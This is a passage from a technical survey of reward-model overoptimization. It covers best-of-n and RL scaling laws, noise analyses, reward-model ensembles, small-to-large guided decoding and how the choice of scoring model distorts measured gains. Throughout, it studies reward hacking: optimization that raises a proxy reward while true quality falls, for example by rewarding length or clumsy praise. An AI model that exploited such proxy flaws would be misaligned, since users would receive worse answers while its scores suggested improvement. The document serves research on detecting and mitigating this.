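$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, which trains the model to raise the proxy reward instead of selecting among its answers. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper initial rise, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier turn.

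The best-of-n curve is a parabola in $d$. The gold reward peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the base model's level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Past the peak, the gold reward declines slowly as $n$ increases. If it peaks at $n = 100$, the formula implies a loss of 17% of the gain by about $n = 3{,}750$ and all of it near $n = 5$ million.

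Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran best-of-n up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the curve fitted to the earlier points predicted the new ones well. This is better evidence than a close fit to data they had already seen, since a formula with two free parameters can match many smooth curves. They did not test the formula for reinforcement learning on new data in this way. They checked that fits to small divergences extended to larger ones, but they had already seen the results for larger ones when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very weak optimization. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

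Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for its gold reward to peak and then to fall. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards and later reached a higher gold peak. Proxy reward is probably a fairer horizontal axis than divergence for comparing two guidance methods that share a proxy.

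The experiments also tested a penalty on divergence, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was the same as that of stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Proxy size, data and the base model

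Larger proxies allowed a higher gold reward. With a base model of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons, both coefficients of the best-of-n formula changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit all proxies and only $\beta$ changed.

More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and repeating the same comparisons did not make up for the shortage. A proxy that guesses at random has a validation loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

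Gao and colleagues compared base models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started from better answers and gained less from selection. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same, even though a more capable model could plausibly find the proxy's mistakes sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

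### Why noise alone does not bend the curve

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can slow the rise of the gold reward but cannot reverse it. A short derivation shows why. Suppose the proxy score is $S = R + \varepsilon$, where $R$ is the true reward and $\varepsilon$ is independent, normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $G(s)$ be the average true reward of answers with score $s$. Gui and colleagues show that

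$$G'(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid S = s)}{\sigma^2}.$$

A variance is never negative, so answers with a higher score are on average at least as good as those with a lower one. A larger $n$ moves the winner towards higher scores and therefore cannot reduce the average true reward, even though much of an extreme score is noise. This conclusion holds for any bounded true reward and any independent noise with a log-concave density, including normal and Laplace noise.

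Because their gold curves fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something besides noise contributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the first possibility for a rule that accepts only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large $n$. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors eventually bring the expected true reward back to the base model's average, as in the analysis by Gui and colleagues. If the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are independent, with tails light enough that extreme errors are very rare, the expected true reward instead grows without limit.

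To find out which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two public reward models. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. A smaller reward model, built on Pythia, also gave close to normally distributed scores to random strings of tokens, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed error would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the errors themselves.

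If heavy tails are unlikely, the remaining explanation is error that depends on the answer, and Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice. Gao and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training comparisons, so the proxy learns to reward length. Strong selection then picks answers longer than almost any in the training data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to such failures outside the training distribution. That would explain why $\beta$ shrinks as proxies grow and become more robust, but they did not test the explanation separately.

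### Noisy labels and ensembles in the open version

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' experiment with public models instead of OpenAI's private ones. Their base model was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, taken from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback. They trained the proxies on one pair of answers for each of 46,000 prompts. They ran best-of-n up to $n = 12{,}500$, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of A100 GPU time.

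The main change Coste and colleagues made was to reverse 25% of the labels at random in some of their runs. They did this because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, while labels that always favor the response with the higher gold score are perfectly consistent. With the noisy labels, the gold curves followed much the same pattern as Gao and colleagues', but without the noise, overoptimization was hard to see at any $n$ that was practical to test. An experiment with perfectly consistent labels may therefore miss a fall in the gold score that inconsistent human labels would produce.

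This is consistent with the argument about independent noise. Reversing training labels makes the proxy score certain kinds of answer wrongly, so its errors depend on the answer rather than being random numbers added to each finished score.

The random seed used in training also affected whether a proxy overoptimized. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same clean labels with different seeds. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak support for the hypothesis that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, and this result counts against it. A curve from a single proxy may therefore not be typical of proxies with the same size and training data.

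The differences between seeds suggested a remedy: use all five proxies as an ensemble. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_5$. The first takes the mean. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest of the five. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement,

$$r_{\text{UWO}} = \bar{r} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} (r_i - \bar{r})^2,$$

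where $\bar{r}$ is the mean and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose four proxies give an answer a reward of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give a second answer 1.5. The mean prefers the first answer, by 2 to 1.5. The worst-case rule prefers the second, by 1.5 to 1, and so does the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, by 1.5 to 0.

In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules beat the average single proxy. At the largest $n$, the gold reward was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The mean still overoptimized when the labels were noisy, while the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no fall in gold reward up to $n = 12{,}500$. Despite the large gain in average reward with noisy labels, the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than a single proxy's answer on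 only about 58% of prompts, with little difference between the rules (57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the uncertainty-weighted rule). The five proxies shared a pretrained model and all their training data, and no rule for combining them can correct a mistake that all of them make.

### Peak reward and the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data without finding a formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model is Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies are Qwen3 models in three sizes. The training prompts came from a public chatbot arena, and about a third of them concern coding. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. For the test, the same model generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts.

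| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model | 6 billion | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Proxies | 3 million to 3 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Base model | 1.2 and 6 billion | 1.4 billion | 4 billion |
| Most training comparisons | 90,000 | 46,000 | 300,000 |
| Reversed labels | None | None or 25% in the main runs | None or 34% |
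| Largest $n$ | 60,000 | 12,500 | 8,192 |

A simple model of selection suggested the form of the law. Imagine a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent, normally distributed draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes any given answer suitable with probability $p$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and it contains no information about the rest. The most a selector can do is find the best of those $2pM$. The highest of $m$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean, so the data limit the gain. A divergence budget of $K$ nats sets a separate limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together they give

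$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a selector can come close to this bound. Their construction compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking of those answers. The selector then picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. When both budgets are large, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit. Noisy labels do not change the form of the law, but more data is needed before it appears.

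For best-of-n, $K$ is close to $\log n$, so the bound implies that the largest useful $n$ should grow as a power of the number of comparisons $M$, somewhere between $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$. But the bound only limits the gain. Once the data can't support any more gain, the bound is flat, so it does not explain why the gold reward then falls.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n with each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this maximum across ten training sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$. The fit was almost as good when they replaced best-of-n with a softer rule that weights all 8,192 answers by the exponential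 of their proxy reward. Returns to data diminish very quickly on this curve, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and a paired test found no significant difference between the two formulas. With noisy labels, $\log M$ did slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. Such close results are unsurprising, because two curves of these forms that agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The larger proxies support the square root better. With clean labels, the tests favoured it over $\log M$ for both the 1.7- and the 4-billion-parameter proxies, although the margins were small, such as 97.0% against 96.3% for the largest proxy under the softer rule.

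A larger $M$ also means more prompts and more training updates. The researchers enlarged the training set by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons each. Each proxy made one pass through its data in batches of 600, so updates rose from 1 to 500. The curve therefore combines the effects of more labels, more varied prompts and longer training. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes suggests that longer training alone adds little, but the experiment does not separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied prompts. A team that collects many more comparisons on the same few prompts might not see the same gains.

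A proxy's recorded peak is lower than its true peak if its gold curve is still rising at $n = 8{,}192$, which is most likely for the proxies with the most data. The theory also assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, they were skewed towards low values. The law still fitted well, which suggests that it does not depend on exact normality. It is unknown whether the law holds for human preferences, and Aouad and colleagues leave that test to future work.

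### From gold scores to human readers

The synthetic design is good at showing the shape of a curve, the direction of a trend and the effect of changing one variable, but not how much a failure matters to people. A drop of 0.2 standard deviations in gold reward, for example, has no fixed equivalent in human preference, and some readers might not notice the difference.

*AlpacaFarm* provides the closest check of the synthetic results against human judgment. It trained proxies on human labels, optimized against them with best-of-n and two training methods, and had crowdworkers compare the resulting answers with those from an OpenAI model. As in the synthetic experiments, the human win rate rose with the proxy reward up to a point and then fell. A pool of simulated annotators with added label noise reproduced this pattern, but a single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though it agreed with the human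 majority more often than the pool did (68% against 65%). This is probably because repeated GPT-4 labels varied much less than repeated human labels, and the proxies trained on them were better.

For best-of-n, the loss in human preference looks small. The reported win rates are 51% at $n = 16$ and 50.7% at $n = 1{,}024$, against 44.3% without guidance, with an error of nearly two points on both the 50.7% and 44.3% figures. The extra thousand samples per prompt brought no benefit and no visible harm. The experiment used one base model with 7 billion parameters and one set of instructions, so the results don't establish a general rate for converting gold rewards into human preference.

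A recent use of this design shows how much a conclusion can depend on the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied training rather than decoding, with short stories as the task. Its gold model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. It labelled data for smaller judges, which were then used to train story-writing models. In seven of eight matched settings, judges that answer at once produced better writers than judges that reason first, by the gold model's ratings. When a different, much larger judge compared stories from two of these settings, it chose those from writers trained with the answer-at-once judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is compatible with no difference.

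In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the winning model also began with the same line. Pairwise gold ratings are poorly suited to catch this defect.

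## Gold-reward tests of small models guiding large ones

In most of the experiments so far, the proxy was a reward model that ranked finished answers. Logit arithmetic and chunk-level beam search instead use a small tuned model and its untuned version to guide a base model that may be many times larger. Zhou and colleagues adapted the synthetic design to this case, using a guide with 124 million parameters and base models with up to 8 billion.

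### One gold model for labels and scores

The tests used two tasks. In the first, the model continues the opening of a film review, and the gold reward favours a positive tone. This reward is the log of the probability that a public classifier gives to "positive" minus the log of the probability it gives to "negative". In the second, the model summarizes Reddit posts, and the gold reward comes from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained on human comparisons of summaries. On held-out data, the classifier was right 92.8% of the time, and the Llama-2 model agreed with the human choice 73.6% of the time.

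The gold model labelled pairs of answers, choosing the first as better with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. When two answers' rewards differed by one point, it labelled the lower-scoring one as better 27% of the time. Gao and colleagues' labels always favoured the higher score.

The guide, a GPT-2 model, learned from these labels in two stages. It first learned to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers, which taught it the format and produced the "untuned" model. It was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Because both versions had learned the format, the difference between them mostly reflects the preferences.

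The pair then guided two larger GPT-2 models (774 million and 1.5 billion parameters), Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 1,000 test prompts per task. The same gold model scored the results, so as in the earlier synthetic experiments, the scores do not reveal the gold model's own mistakes.

The film-review reward comes from a classifier that measures tone, so clumsy praise can score as well as good writing. In one sample, the larger model continued "While I don't consider myself" by praising a show that "has its own unique style and style of storytelling that works". The gold reward was 5.19, equivalent to a 99.4% probability of positive sentiment.

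On summarization, chunk-level beam search with four beams, four continuations per beam and five-token chunks clearly beat best-of-16 and logit arithmetic, and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models. All the base models except the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 already summarized better than the tuned guide, so guidance did more than raise them to the guide's level. On film reviews, logit arithmetic came first on the two GPT-2 models, the only ones that share the guide's vocabulary, and chunk-level beam search came second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", is enough to change the tone of a review, while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

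### Beam width and chunk length

With the total fixed at 16 candidates, film reviews did best with a single beam and 16 continuations, while summaries did best with eight beams and two continuations each. With four beams and four continuations each, shorter chunks improved the reviews, but summaries did best at an intermediate chunk length.

Shorter chunks steer harder, so the summarization result looks like a turning point. Overoptimization is one possible cause. Another is that the guide's score for an unfinished summary may be a poor forecast of the finished one. The method relies on the relation

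$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} = V^*(x, y') - V^*(x),$$

where $y'$ is the unfinished answer. $V^*$ is the final reward to expect, less a penalty for divergence, if the ideal tuned model writes the rest. In the search, however, the large base model writes the rest, and it may continue differently. With shorter chunks, the program discards candidates on the strength of such forecasts more often.

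Zhou and colleagues plot only the gold reward, but the proxy reward of the finished summaries would help to separate the two explanations. If the proxy reward kept rising as the chunks got shorter, the cause would be overoptimization, but if it fell, poor forecasts would be more likely.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), gives the forecasting explanation some support. The researchers kept the gold models and the GPT-2 guide but also trained a separate function to predict the final reward from a fragment. On both tasks, chunk-level search raised the gold reward more with this function than with the log-probability difference. The log-probability difference worked better for token-by-token steering of film reviews.

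Chunk length also matters in tree search, which can return to a branch it set aside earlier. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the two tasks with this method in *W2S-AlignTree*. Single-token steps generally worked best for film reviews, and slightly longer chunks for summaries.

### Unequal tuning and unequal steering

Zhou and colleagues gave logit arithmetic an advantage by reporting its best result from five strengths, while their own search used one setting throughout. This makes the search's win on summarization more convincing. On film reviews, the best multiplier for logit arithmetic was 4, the highest they tried, so a higher one might have done better. The experiment did not show where raising the multiplier stops helping.

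The comparison with best-of-n matches the number of samples but not the distance from the base model, because the search can move further away with every chunk. Without a curve of gold reward against divergence, it's unclear whether the search uses the guide's signal better or just steers more strongly. The paper warns that strong steering can cause large divergence and overoptimization.

Ding and colleagues' comparison is uneven in the opposite direction. They report their tree search's results at the best of three exploration settings and, for summaries, the best of three chunk lengths. They ran chunk-level beam search only with five-token chunks, even for film reviews, where Zhou and colleagues had found that shorter chunks work better. Some of the tree search's lead may come from this extra tuning.

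### Off-the-shelf guides on AlpacaEval 2.0

For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues used two public 7-billion-parameter model pairs, Zephyr and Tulu, to guide chat models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own, and the scores are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for its preference for longer answers. On their own, the tuned guides scored 13.2% (Zephyr) and 9.5% (Tulu).

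| Base model | Unguided | Zephyr, best-of-n | Zephyr, search | Tulu, best-of-n | Tulu, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

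The paper's headline result is that guidance from a much weaker model raises Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%. Using the same guide to choose the best of four complete answers (best-of-n) achieves more than half of that gain, reaching 36.6%. Best-of-n beat the unguided model in nine of the ten cases, which contradicts the paper's description of it as mostly scoring between the guide and the base model. The search beat best-of-n in all ten, although some of the margins are under one point.

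The follow-up repeated part of this test, and the differences between the two sets of results give a rough idea of the noise. Unguided Llama-2-70b-chat scored 16.2% in the first paper and 16.9% in the second. With Tulu as the guide, chunk-level search gained 2.9 points in the first and 1.6 in the second. Logit arithmetic gained 0.4 points and then lost 0.9, so its effect on this model is too small for the test to detect.

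Zhou and colleagues did not tune the large chat models directly because they could not reproduce the guides' training. They also did not test the search on tasks with correct answers. They ask whether it can improve a model on such tasks or only adapt its existing knowledge and skills to human preferences, which can't be determined from a higher win rate.

### The four comparisons and the gap recovered

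A sound test of small-to-large guidance compares the guided model with the large model alone, the small tuned model alone, and the large model tuned directly on the guide's training data, all on the same prompts. The last comparison shows what ordinary tuning would have achieved.

A common summary of these scores is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{guided}} - R_{\text{floor}}}{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{floor}}}.$$

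$R_{\text{direct}}$ is the score of the directly tuned large model. The floor is usually the score of the large model alone, but it can also be that of the small tuned model. Because the formula uses only differences, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the result, but it does change a percentage increase in reward. Ding and colleagues report a 15.9% improvement on summaries, from 1.89 with beam search to 2.19 with tree search. If ten were added to every score, the same improvement would be 2.5%.

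Their film-review experiment includes all four scores. Llama-3 8B scored 2.25 alone, 4.53 with chunk-level beam search and 4.82 after direct tuning. The search recovered $(4.53 - 2.25)/(4.82 - 2.25)$, or 89%, of the gap between the unguided and directly tuned model. The small guide scored 4.09 by itself, which is already 72% of the way across that gap. Best-of-16 scored 3.98, so running the guide alone would have taken less compute and scored higher. Measured from the guide's score instead of the unguided model's, the search recovered only 60% of the gap.

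| Base model | Unguided | Beam search | Directly tuned | Gap recovered, floor = unguided | Gap recovered, floor = guide alone (4.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 1.95 | 4.70 | 5.01 | 90% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.51 | 4.35 | 4.86 | 85% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.26 | 4.36 | 4.88 | 86% | 34% |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.43 | 102% | 115% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.25 | 4.53 | 4.82 | 89% | 60% |

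Depending on the choice of floor, the share for GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 is either nearly 100% or about a third. Llama-2's share exceeds 100% because the directly tuned model is the result of one training run, and guidance can beat it. The share becomes unstable when the directly tuned model barely beats the floor, since a small error in either score then changes it greatly. The share also describes a single guidance strength, so it can still be high for a method past its turning point.

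Other recent tests differ in what they compare the guided model with. *GenARM* (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores individual tokens to guide Tulu 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of the gap in judged win rate, measured from the unguided large model. *LLMdoctor* (2026) also used a 7-billion-parameter guide, and its guided 70-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 82.5%, against 82.0% for the directly tuned model. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Llama-3.1 8B guided by a pair of 1-billion-parameter models beat both the unguided large model and the small tuned model. *UniARM* (2026) guided a 65-billion-parameter model with 7-billion-parameter reward models and reports gains over two rival guides, but that comparison doesn't show how much any of the guides adds to the base model.

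Ding and colleagues give no scores for directly tuned models on summaries, but the other scores show some clear failures. Best-of-16 lowered the gold reward of three of the eight base models. Llama-2-7b-chat's gold reward fell from 2.14 to 1.81 with best-of-16 and to 1.33 with chunk-level beam search. Best-of-n cannot lower the average proxy reward, so if the unguided answers came from the same sampling settings, these three falls are overoptimization at only 16 samples.

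The quality of the guide also matters. Ding and colleagues scored eight base models on general instructions, using two public reward models not used for guidance. Chunk-level beam search lowered the score in five of the 16 cases with a 1-billion-parameter Llama guide, and in 11 with a half-billion-parameter Qwen guide. Their tree search lowered it in none with the Llama guide and three with the Qwen guide.

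### A picker and an oracle

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, separate the model that selects answers from the one that scores them. They train an "oracle" reward model on the full training split of a preference dataset. They use a 10% sample of the same split to train a "picker" reward model and to tune the language model by DPO. The picker chooses among samples in best-of-n, and the oracle only scores the results. The oracle is more accurate than the picker on held-out comparisons, for example 76.2% against 69.5% on the UltraFeedback dataset. Since the picker's data are part of the oracle's, both can learn the same labelling mistakes. For two of the six datasets, Skywork and Nectar, the paper uses public reward models as oracles instead.

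This is not a test of a small model guiding a large one. The method guides a model with its own tuned version. At each step, it takes the token with the highest ratio of tuned to untuned probability,

$$y_t = \arg\max_{v} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v)} \quad \text{among tokens with } \pi_{\text{DPO}}(v) \ge c \cdot \max_{v'} \pi_{\text{DPO}}(v'),$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before preference tuning and $c$ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. At $c = 1$, normally only the tuned model's favourite token remains, which is ordinary greedy decoding. Lowering $c$ admits less likely tokens and so steers harder. Without any cut-off, the text usually degenerates, because a tiny change in the probability of a rare token can produce a huge ratio.

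In the main experiments, the method had the highest average oracle reward for all four models on all six datasets. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama on Skywork, it scored 13.7, compared with 8.5 for greedy decoding, 9.0 for best-of-2 and 10.0 for a form of logit arithmetic. Those models had been tuned with small add-on weight matrices. When all the weights were tuned instead, the lead shrank, and another method scored higher in four of twelve comparisons.

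The paper also varies the guidance strength. Averaged over three datasets, the oracle reward peaked at a cut-off of about 0.1 to 0.2. In a separate test that replaced the token-by-token choice with beam search over the same ratio, the oracle reward fell quickly as the number of beams grew. Berdoz and colleagues compare this drop to overoptimization. Applying the ratio only where the model was uncertain about the next token prevented it.

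Two other experiments limit how far the results apply to small guides. When the researchers subtracted a general 1- or 3-billion-parameter chat model from an 8-billion-parameter tuned model, instead of the tuned model's own untuned version, the oracle rewards were much lower on all three datasets. When they tuned the model by reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the method lowered the Skywork reward to 3.0, from 7.2 under greedy decoding. The ratio seems to be a useful reward only for models trained in certain ways.

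Forty human raters made 502 comparisons among the five decoding methods on the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model. Their ranking had the same winner as the oracle's but ordered the other methods differently. They preferred the new method to greedy decoding of the tuned model 58.7% of the time. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the ten possible pairs, that figure comes from about 50 judgments and could easily be due to chance. The raters placed best-of-2 last, below even the model without preference tuning, while it was third in the oracle's ranking.

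### Tests that vary the guidance strength

*ProxyThinker* (2025) is one of the few tests from 2025 and 2026 that vary the strength of small-to-large guidance and score the output with a signal independent of the guide. It uses a small model trained for visual reasoning to guide a larger one by logit arithmetic, with multipliers from 0.1 to 1.5. Multipliers up to 1.0 improved on the base model, and towards 1.5 the results approached those of the small model alone. The paper treats the small model as the limit of an infinite multiplier, but in the formula's actual limit, the logit difference alone decides the next token. Berdoz and colleagues found that this rule degenerates without a cut-off. Much stronger guidance could therefore do worse than the small model.

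*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) varies how much of the generation a value model steers. When the value model was much smaller than the base model, steering even less than in the paper's standard setting often gave the best results. This fits Gan and colleagues' finding that pairings did worse when the guide supplied more than about a fifth of the tokens.

The clearest rise and fall in scores comes from image generation. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) transfers the difference between a small tuned image model and its untuned version to a larger model. As the strength of this transfer increased, every metric rose and then fell, with rewards for human preference and correct composition peaking at multipliers of about 2 to 4. The paper calls the decline over-optimization, but over-steering would be more accurate if the falling metrics include the reward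 that the small model was tuned to raise.

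## How the choice of scoring model changes the result

Guided answers can look better or worse depending on which model scores them. In the extreme case, the same model guides and scores. More often, the guide and the scorer are separate models that share a source of error, such as the same training data, or one was trained on labels from the other.

### One reward model for steering and scoring

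The evaluation of *ARGS* is an early example of the extreme case, in which the same reward model steers the text and scores it. Khanov and colleagues report that token scoring raised the average reward on test prompts by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the base model's top token. They also used this reward model to choose their settings, taking the reward weight and number of candidate tokens that gave the highest average reward on validation prompts. The result does show that scoring unfinished fragments can raise the reward of finished answers, which was not guaranteed. But choosing the steering strength by proxy reward protects only against over-steering, which lowers that reward, and not against overoptimization, which raises it while the quality of the text falls.

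*ARGS* also reports two measures that do not depend on the reward model. Diversity, which falls when the text repeats itself, was generally higher with guidance than under greedy decoding. Coherence, the similarity between prompt and answer, stayed about the same at weights of 0.5 and 1 but dropped when the weight became too large. These measures can distinguish methods with similar rewards. In a second test, on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, *ARGS* and a model tuned by reinforcement learning had average rewards of 5.98 and 5.88 but coherence of 0.390 and 0.264. Still, a fluent, relevant and false answer would score well on both measures, so they cannot rule out overoptimization.

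In a more independent check on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the guided answer at least as good as the greedy one 64.3% of the time. Against two ordinary sampling methods, which pick at random among likely tokens, the figures were only 54.3% and 55.3%. Ties count as successes, so two equally good methods would both score above 50% if any comparisons tied. Much of the advantage over greedy decoding may therefore come from avoiding repetition, which ordinary sampling also does. In one of the paper's examples, the greedy answer contains the same question about strings of Christmas lights twice in a row.

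Wang and colleagues later ran *ARGS* on Qwen3-8B with a different reward model, increasing the guidance strength in four steps from 0.5 to 2. At each step, GPT-4 compared 300 guided answers with unguided ones. There was no sign of reward hacking at 0.5. At higher strengths, the average reward kept rising, but the share of guided answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%.

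They then put a ceiling on the reward that any token could receive. A ceiling of 5 reduced the problem, and a ceiling of 2 removed it at every strength they tried. The ceiling limits how far a large reward can push the model from its original distribution, and they prove that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the ceiling times the strength. Both ceilings also lowered the average reward. A researcher who looked only at that average would have chosen the version without a ceiling, which GPT-4 rated lower at high strengths.

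The two reward models use different scales, so a weight of 1.5 may be strong for one and mild for the other. The rerun therefore does not show that Khanov and colleagues set their weight too high.

### How a shared error enters the measured gain

A formula from Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, makes the effect of the scorer precise. Suppose that guidance with reward $r$ and strength $s$ multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{s r}$ and rescales. If a second reward $g$ scores the result, the average gain on a prompt is

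$$\Delta(r, g) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, w\big), \qquad w(y) = \frac{e^{s\,r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s\,r}\big]},$$

where the covariance and the expectation run over the base model's unguided answers. The weight $w$ is the factor by which guidance changes an answer's probability, so the formula applies to any guidance method once $w$ stands for that factor.

Now write the scorer's reward as the true reward plus an error, $g = u + e$. Covariances add, so

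$$\Delta(r, g) = \mathrm{Cov}(u, w) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, w).$$

The first term is the real gain and the second is the distortion. An inaccurate scorer can still give the right average gain if its errors are unrelated to which answers the guide favours. If the scorer overrates the same answers as the guide, the second term is positive and the gain looks too large, whereas underrating those answers makes the gain look too small.

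A small example shows how this changes a curve. Suppose an answer's quality $q$ and length $\ell$ are independent and normally distributed, both measured in standard deviations from the base model's average. The guide's reward is $q + \ell$, which includes a bonus for length. Readers hardly notice small departures from the usual length but dislike large ones, so the true reward is $q - \ell^2/4$. Guidance of strength $s$ raises the averages of both $q$ and $\ell$ by $s$ and leaves their spread unchanged. The average true reward therefore changes by $s - s^2/4$, and the KL divergence is $s^2$. Plotted against the square root of the KL divergence, the change in true reward is the same kind of parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n.

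One flawed scorer adds a bonus of $\ell/2$ to the true reward, so it shares half of the guide's bias. A second flawed scorer subtracts $\ell/2$ from the true reward. All rewards in the table are changes from the unguided average.

| Strength $s$ | Divergence (nats) | Guide's reward | True reward | Scorer with a length bonus | Scorer with a length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
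| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.75 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

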